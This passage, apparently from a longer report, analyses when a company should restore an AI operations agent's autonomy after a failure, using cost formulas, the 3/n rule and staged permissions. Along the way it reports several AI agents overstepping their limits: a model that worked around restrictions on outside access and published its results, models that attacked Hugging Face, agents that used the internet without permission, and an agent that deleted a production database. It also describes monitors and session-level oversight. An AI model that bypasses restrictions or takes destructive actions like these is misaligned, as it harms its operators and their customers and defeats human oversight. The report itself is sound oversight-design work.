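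Approval with the exemption for emergency actions costs $15,600 a month and pays for itself in five of the nine cases. Approval for every change costs $39,600 and pays for itself in three. Even in those three, the exemption saves $24,000 a month, so the shop should give it up only if reviewing emergency actions would prevent more damage than that.

### What a clean record proves

A few months without a failure do not prove that an agent is safe, though managers may conclude that it is. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses the same problem for surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. It recommends using about 3/*n* as the 95% upper limit on the probability of an event that has not happened in *n* cases, provided *n* is above 30.

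The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures. If each change fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean changes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher than that, at least one of the *n* changes would fail more than 95% of the time.

| Clean record | Changes at 400 a month | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
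| 1 month | 400 | 1 in 133 |
| 3 months | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |
| 6 months | 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 15 months | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The shop needs 15 months, or 6,000 changes, to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 2,000, and a good agent could easily fail the test. An agent that causes damage once in 10,000 changes, a fifth of the target rate, still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in those 6,000 changes. After one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the shop needs roughly 9,500 changes in total, which takes almost two years.

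The shop's record of failures should also include every harmful proposal that an engineer rejected, because those changes would go through if approval were no longer required. If 1 proposal in 2,000 is harmful and engineers stop 60% of those, only 1 in 5,000 causes damage. Removing approval would bring the rate back to 1 in 2,000.

Serious failures can be rare and easy to miss. In a review of its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 (company report, quoted in Willison, 2026). At the shop's pace of 400 changes a month, a failure that rare would occur about once in five years. The rate does not apply directly to production changes, because these were security tests with some of the model's safeguards removed.

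The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A record may look clean only because nobody has found the failure yet, so a company should search its logs before relying on that record.

The 3/*n* rule also requires that the events be independent and that their probability stay constant, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. An agent's actions within a single incident can depend on one another. For example, twenty restarts of the same program in one night are closer to one trial than to twenty. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the DevOps engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it.

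### Why a new model version weakens the record

A new model version breaks the second condition, because its failure rate may differ from the old one's. The new version may be better on average and still fail in ways the old one never did, so even a long clean record from the old version would not predict those failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. It often kept trying when it met technical barriers that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. In one test it spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, then published its results on a public website.

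Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent should not automatically keep its permissions when its model, instructions or tools change. The permissions depend on evidence that applies to the current system. If the evidence no longer applies, the permissions are reduced. They can be expanded again when new evidence arrives, up to a limit that a person has set.

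A record can also lose its value when conditions change, even if the agent has not. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in normal markets, which should lose some of its freedom when a severe disruption hits. The shop's records from quiet months may likewise be of little help in predicting how its agent will perform during the busiest sale of the year.

Shajari's design also blocks actions that someone approved before the agent's permissions shrank. Each approval carries the version number of the permissions in force at the time, and the system rejects the action if that number is out of date. Otherwise an agent could lose its access at noon and still carry out a change approved that morning. Shajari tested the design only in a simulated trading system.

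A software company that restarted its count with every new model might never finish, because no version is likely to stay in use for the 15 months the company needs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 ran Claude Opus 4.6, and by July developers were using Claude Opus 5. The company can keep some of the old evidence by running the new version with read-only access beside the old one and comparing their proposals. It can also test the new version on past incidents. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss how to combine earlier knowledge with a record that contains no failures. The company would still have to justify how closely the old version's record applies to the new one.

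### Why reversible actions can come back sooner

The shop does not need 6,000 clean changes before it lets its agent restart a minor program. Leaving out incident delay, the earlier threshold for an approval gate still applies: *p* must be above *c* / (*f* × *L*). When a failure costs little, a short record is enough to show that the agent is below it. Combining the threshold with the 3/*n* rule gives the number of clean changes needed:

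*n* = 3 × *f* × *L* / *c*

With the shop's figures of $24 per approval and 60% caught, the numbers are as follows.

| Loss from one bad change | Approval stops being worthwhile below | Clean changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (a minor program restarts at a bad moment) | 1 in 12.5 | 38 |
| $5,000 (a wrong setting slows checkout) | 1 in 125 | 375 |
| $150,000 (the agent deletes customer data) | 1 in 3,750 | 11,250 |

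A smaller blast radius lowers *L*, and so does a quick way to undo the change. Adding delayed deletion or a tested backup may therefore shorten the wait to restore access more than collecting months of extra records would. The 95% confidence standard is a convention, and a company might accept 80% for restarts, which cuts the number of clean changes required by almost half.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that maintains a data platform. The agent could run whole workflows alone, but under the paper's framework a human supervisor approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Some of the agent's repairs, such as reprocessing missing data, carry significant risk without oversight. The framework lets the agent act because people can check its output against known facts and undo its repairs, not just because it can do the work.

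### How OpenAI and Anthropic restored access

The most detailed company account of restoring access after a failure appears to be OpenAI's, on the long-running model described above. After the model had bypassed restrictions during limited internal use, OpenAI paused access and did four things before restoring it:

1. It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
2. It trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks.
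3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user.
4. It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

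Any company can copy the replay, which tests whether the repair addresses the actual failure. Passing new tests doesn't guarantee that an agent will work for customers. In VentureBeat's August survey, most organisations that test their agents had seen one pass and then fail customers. Companies should also be careful about rating a miss "low severity". One of OpenAI's misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. On a production system, a company should rate such a miss by what the command could have done.

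OpenAI's good weeks also covered only one use of its models. The day after the post, the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a security test. Restoring access for one kind of work is therefore little reason to restore it for another.

After that attack, OpenAI quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each research workload to decide whether it could resume, starting with safety research, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting. The company admits to "great cost and delays" but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that replaces approval with monitoring should add the cost of that computing power to the formula.

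Anthropic also restarted training in stages after its incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most training resumed after several weeks, while some high-risk training environments stayed closed until a person could review them. In an earlier freeze, in April, the company flagged more than 10% of environments and reinstated each one only after someone had fixed it and it had passed a new review. A software company could likewise require each of its agent's permissions to pass a review before restoring it, instead of restoring the whole role at once.

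### Restoring access in steps

The shop could restore its agent's access in three stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the shop needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised proposals | Investigate faults and propose changes, which an engineer approves one by one | An explanation of the failure, and new credentials if the agent used the wrong ones |
| Reversible actions on minor systems | Restart minor programs and restore their earlier settings without asking | A fix for the cause, a successful replay of the failure, and 38 clean restarts |
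| Wider use | Take reversible actions on checkout and payments | 375 clean changes of this kind, and a tested way to undo each one |

If each month the agent proposes 100 restarts of minor programs and 60 changes to checkout settings, it could reach the second stage in under two weeks and the third in a little over six months. The list does not include permission to delete customer data, because the agent does not need it for this work.

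The organization has to decide who can raise or lower an agent's autonomy. In the design Weber and Taneja (2026) describe in *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent gains autonomy only with evidence and a person's recorded approval, but loses it automatically when quality drops. This makes sense because a mistaken promotion could lead to data loss, which is worse than the delay caused by a mistaken demotion. In their design, as with Azure's network agents, an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill.

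Weber and Taneja's main measure is the share of outputs that a person had to correct, which must be low and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Taken literally, the second condition would hold back an agent that needed no corrections in either period, so the shop should require only that the share stays low. A low share may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, so they recommend planting errors, much like the test requests described earlier. Both work at Pheo, which is developing the system, and their small pilot tested the quality of written answers, not promotions or demotions.

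Malik's network system uses more measures: the share of incidents resolved, the time taken, unnecessary actions, rollbacks, and how often people override the agent. An agent must do well on all of them for a minimum period before it moves up, so it cannot earn promotion through speed alone. Malik does not publish the thresholds.

PegasusAI Studio, where agents help scientists run large computations on shared computers, is an example of waiting for evidence before giving agents more access. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of freedom: "assist", where the agent only proposes actions; "approve", where it acts but asks first about riskier steps; and "autopilot", where it never asks. Under "approve", the default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory,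 partly because doing so could change its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting any workflow, even if the user has switched off other confirmations.

Thareja and colleagues have not moved any kind of action to autopilot. One candidate for autopilot is resubmitting a job after a repair. In one case, the agent rebuilt faulty software packages with the user's approval, and all 55 jobs in the next run finished without a failure. One success is weak evidence, so the system now records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. When the paper appeared, there were no user answers to evaluate yet, and most users were the system's own developers. The method would still suit a software company, because it collects evidence on each kind of action before anyone has to decide whether to move it to autopilot.

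Agents can be used more widely and still have limits. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has said that humans supervise agents poorly when the agents work fast, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* (2026) ("Why Amazon no longer wants humans to supervise certain AIs"). Amazon prefers automated permission policies. At the shop, a fixed maximum for the checkout program's memory could replace approval of changes to it.

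### Expiry dates and triggers for withdrawal

Every temporary restriction should have an end date, as Amazon's 90-day reset did, and a named manager who must renew, relax or end it on that date and record the reason. If the restriction lapses automatically, the agent regains access even if nobody has fixed the cause, while a restriction that continues until someone objects may last for years through neglect.

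After ninety days, the shop will have about 1,200 changes, enough to judge restarts and most settings but far too few to judge rare disasters. It can therefore use that date as a deadline for deciding whether to restore access for reversible actions, while keeping its ban on deletions.

Restored access should expire too. The shop could grant each stage for 60 days, then return the agent to the previous stage unless someone renews the grant. A change of model would end the grant early.

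The company should also write down in advance what will make it withdraw access again, because people under pressure tend to find reasons to continue. OpenAI's on-call staff saw warning signs before the company's models attacked Hugging Face and decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

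For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the test had continued despite such uncertainty. Thirty minutes may be too long when an operations agent is in the middle of a repair. The organization running it might instead suspend write access immediately but leave read access so that diagnosis can continue.

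An agent should lose access the first time it does something serious, such as using someone else's credential or switching off a log. For smaller mistakes, it should lose access only after a set number. Suppose an agent performs 100 restarts a month and the shop accepts that 2% will be harmful. If the shop withdraws access after six harmful restarts in one month, an agent that meets the 2% standard would lose access by chance in fewer than 2% of months. An agent with a true rate of 8% would lose it in about four months out of five.

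### The argument over rare, very large losses

The average loss can obscure the risk of a rare failure that bankrupts the shop. Suppose that, besides the $150,000 failures, 1 change in a million destroys the shop's customer records beyond recovery and costs $30 million. This adds only $12,000 to the expected monthly loss. But the shop has a 2.4% chance of suffering such a failure over five years, and if it goes bankrupt, it won't have later good months to make up the loss. Nor can the shop rely on a clean record, since it would need 3 million changes without such a failure, or 625 years, to show that the rate is below 1 in a million.

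More freedom can also make failures worse. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) argues that an agent limited to advice mostly wastes time when it is wrong, whereas one that can act may make unsafe changes or fail to undo them. Losses recorded under supervision may therefore be a poor guide to losses after it ends.

Restrictions also cause losses that rarely appear in reports. In the invented example, approving every change costs the shop $21,600 a month more than it saves, or about $259,000 a year, which is more than the cost of one of the failures it fears. This loss is easy to overlook because it is spread over many slightly longer outages, while everyone notices a deleted database. A restriction can even cause a very large loss. Malik notes that network faults can spread within seconds, while people take minutes or hours to deal with them, so a repair that waits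 for approval may come after a small fault has become a large one. Requiring approval for every change also leaves the shop with no evidence of how the agent behaves when it acts alone.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply mainly to different actions. The possibility of ruin is a strong reason to forbid an agent from deleting customer data, or to make deletions recoverable, whatever the agent's record. Requiring approval is a weaker protection, because reviewers who catch 60% of harmful changes would only reduce the five-year risk from 2.4% to about 1%. For restarts and settings changes, the largest possible loss is small enough that the average loss is a fair guide, and the hidden harm from delay usually matters more.

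The division between reversible and irreversible actions is imperfect. OpenAI found that a series of individually acceptable actions could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. A company that restores access to reversible actions should therefore also limit how many the agent can take in a row and monitor the whole session. To track the less visible drawbacks of the restrictions, it can log the minutes spent waiting for approval during each incident and the number of proposals engineers rejected for a good reason, then discuss both numbers at the next review.
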